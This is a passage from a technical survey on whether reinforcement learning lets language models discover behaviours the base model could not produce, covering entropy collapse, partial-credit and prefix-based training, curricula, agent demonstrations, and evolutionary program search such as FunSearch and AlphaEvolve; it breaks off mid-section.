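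Sun and colleagues studied a clearer case of initial failure, using a small programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They adapted it from Manufactoria, a computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, the program has to accept every robot whose tape contains a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

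Plain GRPO did not improve the model, because no rollout earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The partial score rose for about 100 updates and levelled off, but almost no programs were fully correct. They then switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. The success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

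Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long period without visible progress. The growth equation for rare successes may be enough to explain it. Each update used 768 rollouts, so if one program in 10,000 was correct after the partial-credit phase, a success would have turned up about once every 13 updates. In that case, the equation predicts a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise. Partial credit probably mattered because it raised the success rate from almost zero to a level where correct programs would turn up during training.

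The same recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where the partial score rose a little but no program ever passed all the tests. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on other families. After practising recognising colour patterns, the model almost completely mastered the original task. Practice on a family of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary digits did not have this effect, so an easier task is a useful stage only if it teaches part of what the harder one needs.

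In a separate experiment, the model wrote programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL trained it on features such as gravity and moving walls separately, it solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. Accuracy stayed near zero when the balls followed an entirely different kind of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) found much weaker results for combining skills in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still failed problems that required both. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in programming because a programmer can join modules, while a mathematical problem may require a new idea about how the skills fit together.

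### Simpler explanations for apparent novelty

Zero successes in 1,024 attempts at a problem are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.3% by the 3/n formula, and zero in 128 attempts with a rate of up to 2.3%. Pooling similar problems lowers the limit. The 32 hardest problems in the artificial language had 32,768 failed attempts in total, which puts their average success rate below about 1 in 11,000. At that rate, a run with hundreds of thousands of rollouts could find dozens of successes. Plain GRPO's failure on Manufactoria is stronger evidence than the 128 attempts, because each GRPO update sampled hundreds of programs.

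The artificial language also limited the length of answers, which matters as much as the number of attempts. With longer answers, the base model might have solved some of the hardest problems one step at a time. RL added a way to solve them in less space. Training also sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each position. If the tests of the base model used the same setting, they may have understated what it could do.

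The choice of prompt is a more serious concern for Yuan and colleagues' result. Their model had just been trained on about 116,000 examples with one function each, and most of its mistakes on nested problems came from working out one function and stopping. It may have learned to expect a single function in every prompt. Adding a worked example of nesting to the prompt could show how much of the failure came from this expectation rather than a lack of ability. This is less of an issue for the small model trained on the artificial language, because there is only one way to pose a problem to it.

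Familiarity with a type of problem can look like a general skill. The Manufactoria tests came from the same family as the training problems, and a single method, adapted to each colour sequence, probably solves them all. Learning that method counts as discovery under a limit of 128 attempts, but it doesn't make the model a better programmer in general. To guard against this confusion, Yuan and colleagues tested functions they had kept out of RL, and Abdulsalam and colleagues changed the variable names.

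Better formatting explains little in these experiments, although it accounted for much of the improvement that Du and colleagues measured on school mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' control was a model that practised single functions. It answered in the same format and scored about 90% on single functions, but still failed on three nested functions. The artificial language used the same notation in pretraining and RL. Unfamiliar syntax could have caused some of the early failures in Manufactoria, but the model still produced hardly any complete solutions after the partial-credit phase taught it to write programs that passed some tests.

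Invalid reasoning is harder to rule out in the artificial language, because the reward didn't require valid steps. RL made invalid steps rare but didn't eliminate them. The logic circuits provide better evidence, because an exact check of every step found no successful answer that relied on an invalid step.

### Whether a new combination counts as a new behaviour

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. They cite research on how people acquire skills by combining simpler ones and practising the result until it becomes a single routine. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare their model's shortcuts with the patterns that experienced chess players recognise at a glance, and with lemmas, which let mathematicians reuse a long derivation as one step. Under any definition stricter than Yuan and colleagues',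 few human discoveries would count as new, because a new proof consists of known rules of inference and a new program consists of known instructions.

The opposing view is that RL only makes the model do more often what its existing knowledge implies. *Select and Improve* supports this view for the ability to combine skills, which RL strengthened but didn't teach from nothing. In the logic circuits, every shortcut the model learned dropped a part whose value never changes, and the one shortcut that worked differently never appeared. The bouncing-ball programs also failed when the task needed a different kind of solution. If "new" means based on a principle that doesn't follow from practised parts, these experiments contain little evidence of new behaviour.

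The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a part. A description is more useful for predicting what training will do if it includes the parts, how often the base model uses each one, and which partial combinations earn reward. Two extreme definitions don't help with that prediction. If tokens are the parts, every text a model writes is a combination of old ones, and RL can never produce anything new. If only whole solutions count as old, even a base model produces something new whenever it answers an unfamiliar question.

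In the five-step example, 1,000 samples from the base model would contain the first step about 100 times but have only a 1% chance of containing the whole chain. The frequency of the first step is a better guide to what staged training can achieve than the frequency of the whole chain.

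## Methods that bring unreachable behaviour within reach

Training in stages requires a first stage at which the model sometimes succeeds. Many hard problems have no such stage because every rollout fails. Researchers have tried to solve this by changing one of five things.

| What the method changes | Examples | Where a first success can come from |
|---|---|---|
| How varied the attempts are | entropy bonuses, looser clipping | choices the model would otherwise seldom make |
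| How many attempts it makes | larger groups, longer runs | more draws from the same distribution |
| Which attempts earn reward | novelty bonuses, partial credit, pass@k as the reward | unusual or half-successful attempts that lead closer |
| Where an attempt starts | the opening of an earlier solution | the shorter, easier remainder |
| What outside information enters | a teacher's solutions, output from tools | a solution or a fact the model didn't produce |

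Methods that only make the attempts more varied or more numerous still leave RL to find the behaviour. A teacher's solution supplies part of the behaviour in advance, so later success is weaker evidence of what RL can find on its own.

### Why training uses up its own variety

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

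It is 0.69 if two tokens have a probability of 50% each, 0.06 if one has 99% and the other 1%, and zero if the model is certain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, report that entropy dropped sharply early in every kind of run where nobody took steps to prevent it, and that performance levelled off as entropy ran out. Researchers call this entropy collapse. The relation they fitted between entropy and the test score $R$ is

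$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. At zero entropy the score reaches its ceiling, $b - a$. If entropy has fallen from 0.6 to 0.1, the formula implies that the run has already made 87% of the gain it will ever make.

The fall follows from how a small update changes entropy. If the logit of token $v$ changes by $\Delta z_v$, then approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\left(\ln \pi(v),\, \Delta z_v\right)$$

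The covariance is positive when training mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Raising the first logit by a small $\delta$ lowers entropy by about $0.2\delta$, and raising the second by $\delta$ increases entropy by the same amount. But the model samples the likely token nine times as often, so entropy falls unless the rare token receives clearly more reward. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of its own runs and found that this rule predicted the direction of the change in entropy 95.5% of the time, excluding one failed run.

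Other results from Yu and colleagues suggest a much looser link between entropy and performance. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RL algorithms, and the algorithms that kept more entropy did not consistently perform better. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of MATH500 problems in one attempt. Entropy was also higher in failed rollouts than in successful ones, so a high average may partly reflect failed attempts. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once, but the formula of Cui and colleagues still seems safer for describing a single run without entropy control than for predicting which algorithm will do best.

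### Keeping attempts varied

The most direct remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy $H$ to the reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a version that adjusts the multiple during training to hold entropy above a floor. In one setting, the floor was the model's entropy before training, about 0.37.

This kind of bonus rewards any spread in probability, useful or not. A model that is otherwise certain of each token can gain 0.17 in entropy by giving 1% of the probability to random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A 1,000-token answer would have only a 1 in 23,000 chance of containing no random token. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) avoids this by adding a capped entropy term to the advantage and treating the term as a constant. The update then gives extra credit to tokens where the model was uncertain,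 without pushing it to become more uncertain. The method favours these tokens because words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", have higher entropy than others, as do solutions the model has rarely tried.

Another remedy changes the clipping in GRPO. The algorithm stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a set proportion since the rollout, commonly 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore rise to 0.6 in one round of updates, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves, for random rewards, that this upper limit lowers entropy, while the lower limit on tokens with negative advantages raises it. Adjusting the two limits prevented entropy collapse and improved pass@k in its experiments on mathematics.

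Cui and colleagues instead single out the few tokens with the largest covariance. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* (2025), their summary for users of the training library verl, gives the average accuracy on seven mathematical benchmarks:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
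| GRPO with a looser upper clip | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These gains are in accuracy, so they don't show whether any previously unsolvable problem became solvable. Yu and colleagues also tested 7-billion-parameter models with 64 attempts per problem on MATH500. The model trained with KL-Cov solved 94.0% of problems and the one trained with EP-GRPO solved 94.8%. The one trained with DAPO had the best single-attempt score but solved 92.6%. The gap between the highest and lowest results is about 11 problems out of 500. Every trained model whose correct solutions they could classify also used a narrower range of methods than its base model, so these remedies at best slow the loss of variety.

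In one run with Clip-Cov, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as answers grew until they hit the length limit. Almost every rollout then failed, which left the algorithm with hardly any signal to recover from.

More varied sampling also helps less when a behaviour depends on more rare choices. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 roughly triples the probability of an alternative that starts at 1 in 1,000. A behaviour that needs five such choices becomes about 300 times more likely, but its probability only rises from 1 in $10^{15}$ to about 3 in $10^{13}$.

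### Paying for novelty, or for one success in several tries

A novelty bonus rewards an attempt for differing from earlier ones, even if the attempt fails. The bonus can be based on outcomes, for example by adding $\lambda/\sqrt{N}$ to the reward when a final answer appears for the $N$th time. It can also be based on internal representations, growing with the distance between the network's activations on this attempt and on earlier ones. Activations can distinguish two methods that end in the same answer, although they may also differ because of wording alone.

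*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines a bonus for a model that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. A rollout earns an extra 0.1 if no other rollout in the training batch has retrieved the same set of paragraphs. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail and one of them earns the bonus. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, that rollout gets the same advantage as it would for being the only correct one. Without the bonus, the group would provide no training signal. But the bonus only rewards retrieving something different, so whether it leads to a correct answer depends on how many different wrong attempts the model can make.

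Training can also use pass@k itself as the reward, so that a set of $k$ attempts scores 1 if any of them is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the gradient of this reward is

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

With $k = 8$, the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 7.9 for a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore shifts towards hard problems. But for any single problem, the gradient points the same way as in ordinary RL, so the reward doesn't directly favour solutions that differ from one another. It preserves variety by shrinking the updates once the model solves a problem regularly, much like the recipe Nguyen and colleagues used to avoid a loss of coverage.

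*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that this reward made outputs more diverse and then improved single-attempt performance too. It attributes part of the benefit to a change in the success rate at which the total advantage is largest. When advantages are not divided by the spread, that rate is one half in ordinary RL and $1/(k+1)$ under the pass@k reward, or one in nine for $k = 8$. The reward still gives no signal if all $k$ attempts fail.

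### Starting from part of a solution

A model that can't solve a problem from scratch may be able to finish a solution that already has a good opening. Suppose it has the decisive idea once in 1,000 attempts and, once it has the idea, completes the solution one time in ten. It then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and a group of eight rollouts contains a success 0.08% of the time. If the prompt already includes the idea, 57% of groups contain a success.

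Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, take such openings, or prefixes, from the model's own rare successes. Their method, PrefixRL, works as follows:

1. Choose hard problems. They took 1,000 competition problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all of 512 attempts. The model already had instruction tuning and distillation on long solutions.
2. Sample the starting model on each problem until it produces one correct solution.
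3. Cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and attach each opening to the problem.
4. Run RL on the 3,000 problems with openings and the 1,000 originals. The update leaves out the tokens of the supplied opening and covers only what the model writes itself.

The strongest alternative compared with PrefixRL was supervised training on the same solutions followed by RL. With equal total computation, including that used in step 2, PrefixRL's accuracy on the original training problems was more than 45 percentage points higher for Llama and about 30 higher for Qwen3-4B. Drawing more rollouts achieved much less. Standard RL improved only slowly even with 64 attempts per problem instead of 8, and most of its progress came on a small subset of problems.

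The gains carried over to problems outside the training set. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL raised Llama's single-attempt accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%. PrefixRL's lead over the other methods grew from 18 points with 8 attempts to 28 points with 64 attempts, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found for ordinary RL.

None of the training problems was truly out of reach, since step 2 found a correct solution to every one. PrefixRL therefore counts as discovery if the budget is 512 attempts, and as sharpening if the budget is what step 2 needed. Its advantage is that it only has to search once. Assuming some policy can reproduce all the stored solutions exactly, Setlur and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of updates grows with the logarithm of the attempts needed to find a solution. By that bound, a solution that took a million attempts to find needs only about twice as many updates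 as one that took a thousand.

RL also worked about as well when Llama was trained on openings written by Qwen3-4B. In that case, Qwen3-4B supplied part of the behaviour.

### Why practice on the ending changes the beginning

In a separate experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained only on problems with openings and never on the originals. Accuracy rose first for openings of about the trained length, then for shorter ones, and eventually for the problem with no opening. With only very long openings, this took longer, but some improvement appeared by 800 steps.

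Better finishing can't explain a large improvement of this kind. In the example above, a model that finished perfectly but still had the decisive idea once in 1,000 attempts would succeed only that often. The trained model must also have become more likely to produce the idea. Shared weights can explain this, as they probably did in the key-and-hammer puzzles, because much of what makes a theorem useful halfway through a solution also makes it a sensible first suggestion. Setlur and colleagues add that reasoning models often abandon an approach and start over within one answer. A rollout that continues a supplied opening can therefore contain new openings, and these do receive reward.

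One experiment placed another problem and its full solution before the target problem to test how much the connection between the two matters. When both problems called for the same strategy, RL raised the rate of success within four attempts to 63% on the target problem and 60% on the problem in the prompt, which the model had never trained on. RL on the target problem alone reached 18%. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no comparable benefit. The test involved only three problems, so the percentages are weak evidence of how large the effect is elsewhere.

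The model can move away from the strategy it starts with. Setlur and colleagues tracked strategies by keyword. On one problem, more than half of the supplied openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations did too. That share declined steadily during training, while Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in less than 2% of responses, became common. The same shift occurred on the problem without an opening. Imitation would have reinforced the supplied theorem, but PrefixRL rewards only the final answer, so a model that abandons an approach that isn't working can score higher. Ordinary sampling can easily produce a strategy that appears 2% of the time, so RL found the second theorem in the sense that it selected a strategy the model already used occasionally and made it common.

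### A curriculum with a few borrowed solutions

A curriculum orders tasks by difficulty so that the model always practises on something it sometimes solves. A group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability $1-(1-p)^G-p^G$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$. For groups of eight, that is over 99% at a success rate of one half and about 8% at 1 in 100. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combine such an ordering with a small amount of outside help. They went through three rounds of the following steps:

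1. Sample the current model 256 times on each training problem, with three random seeds, and grade the problem by how soon the first correct answer appears.
2. Pick problems that the model solves only after many attempts or not at all, and have a teacher model write solutions to them. The teacher has to check its work midway and consider a second approach. The model then trains on these solutions, 20 to 43 per round.
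3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes the hardest problems but leaves enough others on which some rollouts succeed.

They tested five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Only Qwen2.5-7B was purely pretrained. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed 538 problems in all 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these. The number of unsolved problems fell to 350, which implies that the trained models failed about 38 problems the starting models had solved. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in every comparison.

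Some of the base scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, solved 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, while the purely pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 40%. A tight limit on answer length could cause this, because reasoning models write at length before they answer. If so, part of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RL did slightly better than the curriculum with 256 attempts on two of the three benchmarks. Cai and colleagues' pass@256 figures are consistent throughout, but their single-attempt figures need caution, because they report both 63.9% and 46.1% for the curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.

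It is unclear how much of the result is due to RL, because the comparison has no model given only the teacher's solutions and none that followed the same curriculum without them. The solutions covered a few dozen of almost 2,000 problems, so RL must have extended whatever the model learned from them to other problems. But RL started with help on the hardest problems. Repeating the rounds also helped less than one would expect from the design. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the number of training problems unsolved in 256 attempts fell from 113 to 41 in the first round, then was 43 and 45 in the next two. Only Qwen3-8B kept improving, from 88 to 71, 58 and 48.

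### Demonstrations for models that cannot begin

Some tasks require a model to act as an agent, issuing commands to a computer or another tool and reading the results over many turns. A model without practice in this may fail before it reaches the hard part. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) measured how much demonstrations help in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the report of the OpenThoughts-Agent project. They started from Qwen3-8B, which already had general post-training, and tested on software repair and command-line tasks. The table gives the average percentage solved on three benchmarks.

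| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 2.7 |
| RL only | 3.6 |
| Demonstrations only | 15.1 |
| Demonstrations, then RL | 21.7 |

RL added 6.6 points after training on demonstrations and 0.9 points without it. The demonstrations were complete records of a larger model, GLM-4.7, working through software tasks. In a separate comparison, models trained on output from GLM-4.7 averaged 18.2%, while those trained on output from GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest model, averaged 11.9%.

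Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of RL tasks on these same benchmarks, and the 21.7% was the best result. The worst source left the model at 14.1%, slightly below where it began. The best run used short Python exercises, and the model stopped looping through thoughts and file searches and settled into a short routine of exploring, editing and submitting. Here the demonstrations supplied the behaviour, and RL made it more efficient and reliable. Raoof and colleagues ran each task three times, too few to tell whether RL also let the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

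Demonstrations can reduce coverage when the model already handles the task. Setlur and colleagues found that supervised training on their 1,000 stored solutions sharply lowered entropy, and that pass@64 began to drop about 100 updates into the subsequent RL run. Yue and colleagues found that distillation raised coverage at every budget, but they used many more solutions, which came from a stronger model. A small set of solutions may mostly teach the model to repeat them. This risk hardly mattered for Qwen3-8B in the agent tasks because it had so little coverage to lose.

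### Feedback over many turns

Tools also bring in information, in smaller pieces and only when the model calls them. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent first has to search for the film and then for the director. If it can search only once, drawing more samples doesn't help unless it can produce one of the facts without searching. Zhai and colleagues therefore vary both the number of attempts $k$ and the number of turns $T$ allowed in each.

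Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 200 questions, either with GRPO or by supervised training on solutions built from the questions' annotated evidence. Each model then had 64 attempts at each problem, with up to five searches per attempt on tasks that allowed searching. The table shows how many of the 100 problems each model solved.

| Type of problem | Starting model | Supervised training | RL |
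|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do when it has to chain searches. On those questions RL gained five problems and lost one, but this difference could be chance. RL also gained three and lost three mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence that RL does better than supervised training is stronger, because of the ten chained questions that only one of the two models solved, the RL model solved nine.

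In the paper's own analysis, the mechanism is also closer to sharpening than the conclusion suggests. Among the search strategies the model already used, RL favoured those that more often led to a correct answer. Most of the improvement came from how the model used the retrieved text.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that RL models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew on four kinds of task: programming over several turns, calling tools, querying databases and crossing a grid with hazards. The lead shrank when the models had fewer turns, and on some tasks the base models did better.

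To find out why, the researchers put the base and RL-trained versions of Qwen3-4B in identical situations and compared their next actions, averaging over 16 samples. The RL model's action was better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of grid situations. When the researchers had just inserted a mistake, its action was better in 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. Continuing from those mistakes, the RL model solved 38.5% of programming tasks and 51.3% of grid tasks, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the base model.

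Better recovery can greatly raise an agent's success rate even if the agent makes just as many mistakes. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one wrong 30% of the time. It finishes 20% of tasks if it repairs half of its mistakes, and 54% if it repairs 80% of them. Repairs take extra turns, which would explain why the lead disappears when turns are limited. The agent also needs feedback from the environment to notice its mistakes, so part of the success comes from that feedback.

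Zhu and colleagues then asked whether the base model could have produced the RL model's successful runs. The base model gave the individual actions in those runs nearly the same probability as its own actions. But for whole runs, the logarithm of the ratio between the RL model's probability and the base model's reached about 228, compared with 26 for the base model's own successful runs. They suggest this may be why the base model rarely completes such sequences. But the ratio covers every word of the reasoning as well as the actions, and many other texts would carry out the same plan. The ratio shows that the RL model writes differently, but the base model's success rate over many samples is a better measure of whether it can do the task.

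## Population-based search over programs and model weights

Population-based search can accumulate progress in a collection of programs instead of in the model's weights. Its best-known results are in mathematics, where a computer can score a construction quickly and often exactly.

### One generation of FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a fixed language model with a scoring program. One of the paper's problems is to find the largest cap set in $n$ dimensions. The points are all the lists of $n$ digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2, and a cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, which form too many collections to try them all.

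FunSearch doesn't ask the model for the points themselves. The researchers wrote a short program that adds points one at a time, always taking the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The model rewrites only the function that sets the priorities, which at first gives every point the same value. One generation has four steps:

1. Choose parents. The system picks one of several separate sub-populations, called islands, and draws two earlier functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
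2. Propose a change. The prompt shows the two functions in order of score, as versions 0 and 1, followed by the empty heading of version 2. The model fills in version 2.
3. Run and score. The evaluator builds a cap set with the new function and counts its points. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set.
4. Store. A valid function joins the island its parents came from.

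Within an island, FunSearch groups functions that score the same on every test input. It then picks group $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

If two groups differ by 4 points, FunSearch is about 7 times as likely to pick the better one at a temperature $T$ of 2, and about 55 times as likely at 1. The temperature falls as the island fills up and periodically jumps back up, so the search alternates between trying varied parents and concentrating on the best. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the weaker half of the islands and restarts each one from the best function on a surviving island.

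With about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of at least one success, so a single failed search is weak evidence that the method cannot find a solution.

### How a fixed model reaches programs it would hardly ever write

Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, write the proposal step as

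$$x_{t+1} \sim q(\,\cdot \mid P_t, S_t)$$

where $x_{t+1}$ is the new program, $S_t$ the chosen parents and $P_t$ the rest of the prompt. The model $q$ stays the same throughout, but the parents and the prompt change. A program that improves one line of its parent may be quite likely when the parent is in the prompt, and almost impossible when the prompt contains only the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model's suggestions as marginal improvements that the evolutionary procedure accumulates, much as RL does when it trains on short chains before long ones.

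Matrix multiplication is an example of what such a search can find. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Some older methods also need fewer than 49, but they can't be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. The new method can, and applying it at six levels multiplies two matrices with 4,096 rows using about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that doesn't need complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, and works in any number system where one can divide by 2.

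AlphaEvolve follows the same cycle as FunSearch, but its models edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and their prompts include scores and other feedback. It needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions. For the matrix problem, it started from a standard optimisation program that searches for multiplication methods numerically. It reached the successful version after 15 rounds of changes to the optimiser, the starting values, the loss function and the way noise entered the search. To write that version in a single attempt, the model would have had to make all of those changes at once. Novikov and colleagues don't estimate how often it would do so, which makes it hard to quantify how far the final program is from the model's first attempts.

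The programs also do much of the searching. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, usually had AlphaEvolve write search programs instead of constructions. Each program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it, so one call to the model could start a search through millions of candidates. Early programs made large, rough improvements, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used the same arrangement for a program that ran for about five hours on one graphics processor, and each generation started from its parent's best solution.

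A record construction found in this way may have almost no probability under the language model, even at the end of the search, because the model only had to write code that could find it. Because the weights haven't changed, the same model with a fresh prompt is no more likely to solve the problem than before the search.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the search. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, which contain, for every point in the space, all the other points of some line through it. In a plane with $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out only about $q \log q$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found constructions that achieved this faster growth rate, and eventually matched the known result. The first search's failure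 therefore didn't prove that the system couldn't produce such constructions.

### Search compared with independent attempts

Scoring a million programs and keeping the best would produce some good results even without an archive. Novikov and colleagues tested what the archive adds by running a version of AlphaEvolve that always showed the model the same initial program. The full system did better on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central one.

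Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, made a stricter comparison and got a less favourable result. His agents wrote programs that find recurring patterns in DNA. Each program's score was the probability that it would rank a real sequence above a decoy. He ran each of ten loop designs ten times, with 15 rounds per run in which the agent could build on its earlier work. The baseline was the best of 15 independent programs from the same model, GLM-4.7, so each run and its baseline had the same number of evaluations.

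| Method | Average best score after 15 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Loop with hypotheses, predictions and written reviews | 0.794 |
| Best of 15 independent programs | 0.846 |
| Loop with only the problem, the baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |

Seven of the ten loop designs failed to beat independent attempts made with one of the two prompts. The most elaborate loop did worse than independent attempts and used more than seven times as many tokens. Only the simplest loop clearly beat independent attempts with both prompts. Its advantage disappeared on a separate test with real genomic data, where its best program scored 0.874 and the best of about 200 independent programs scored 0.876.

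Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what training put into their weights, and that AlphaEvolve was right to rely on populations and outside selection. But each of his loops used a single agent refining its own work, so these results don't measure how well a population does. The task also left little room for improvements to accumulate, because independent programs already averaged 0.76 to 0.78. An archive should help more when a good solution needs many separate changes and each one raises the score.

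### Keeping candidates that score badly

A change that later proves essential can lower the score at first. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the standard paper on novelty search, studied this problem by evolving controllers for simulated robots that had to cross a maze. Scoring the controllers by distance to the exit led robots into dead ends near the exit, because the correct route first led away from it.

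Novelty search ignores the distance to the exit and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones. If $b(x)$ describes the behaviour of candidate $x$, in this case where the robot stops, its novelty is the average distance to the $k$ most similar behaviours on record:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(b(x), b_i\big)$$

On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and selection by distance in 3. Once many robots had stopped in the dead ends, stopping there again scored low for novelty, so the search moved on to the rest of the maze. This works when the number of different behaviours is limited. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could always do something new by wandering further away, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

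*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, which combines novelty with score. The user chooses a few features of behaviour and divides each into bands, creating a grid of cells. The algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, changes it, and works out the new candidate's score and cell. It keeps the new candidate if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one. In the paper's experiments, which included neural networks and soft robots, MAP-Elites tended to find better top candidates than methods that selected by score alone.

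For programs, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions length and code complexity as possible features. Suppose a short program scores 90 and a long one scores 60. If only the top scorers survive, the long program soon disappears. In a grid divided by length, it competes only with other long programs, so it stays available as a parent, and a later change may take it past 90. The drawback is that the search also explores many cells that never lead to a better program. Five features with ten bands each give 100,000 cells, more than the number of programs AlphaEvolve usually tries.

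AlphaEvolve's database keeps its programs varied by combining ideas from MAP-Elites with islands. Georgiev and colleagues report that runs with only the strongest model sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper, weaker one, probably because different models suggest different approaches. However, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate Nikodym constructions.

### Where program search gets stuck

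The archive can also hinder a search, because a prompt full of past attempts makes similar attempts more likely. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, ran more than 200 searches of 1,000 steps each to study this and found that searches without early success rarely recovered. One task was to infer an oscillator's equation of motion from data. Across ten runs of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, the best run's error was about 1,200 times smaller than the worst run's.

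Yan and colleagues attribute much of this to the history of attempts in the prompt. Most attempts fail, so the history fills with failures and the model keeps returning to the same flawed ideas. Their system therefore separates general ideas from individual experiments. It limits the number of experiments per idea, replaces old experiments with a short summary, and drops the weakest ideas. It keeps a permanent list of dropped ideas so that the model doesn't rediscover them.

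A second remedy is to go back when progress slows. If $s_t$ is the lowest error so far and $r$ is the target, the progress in one step is

$$R_t = \frac{s_{t-1}-s_t}{s_{t-1}-r}$$

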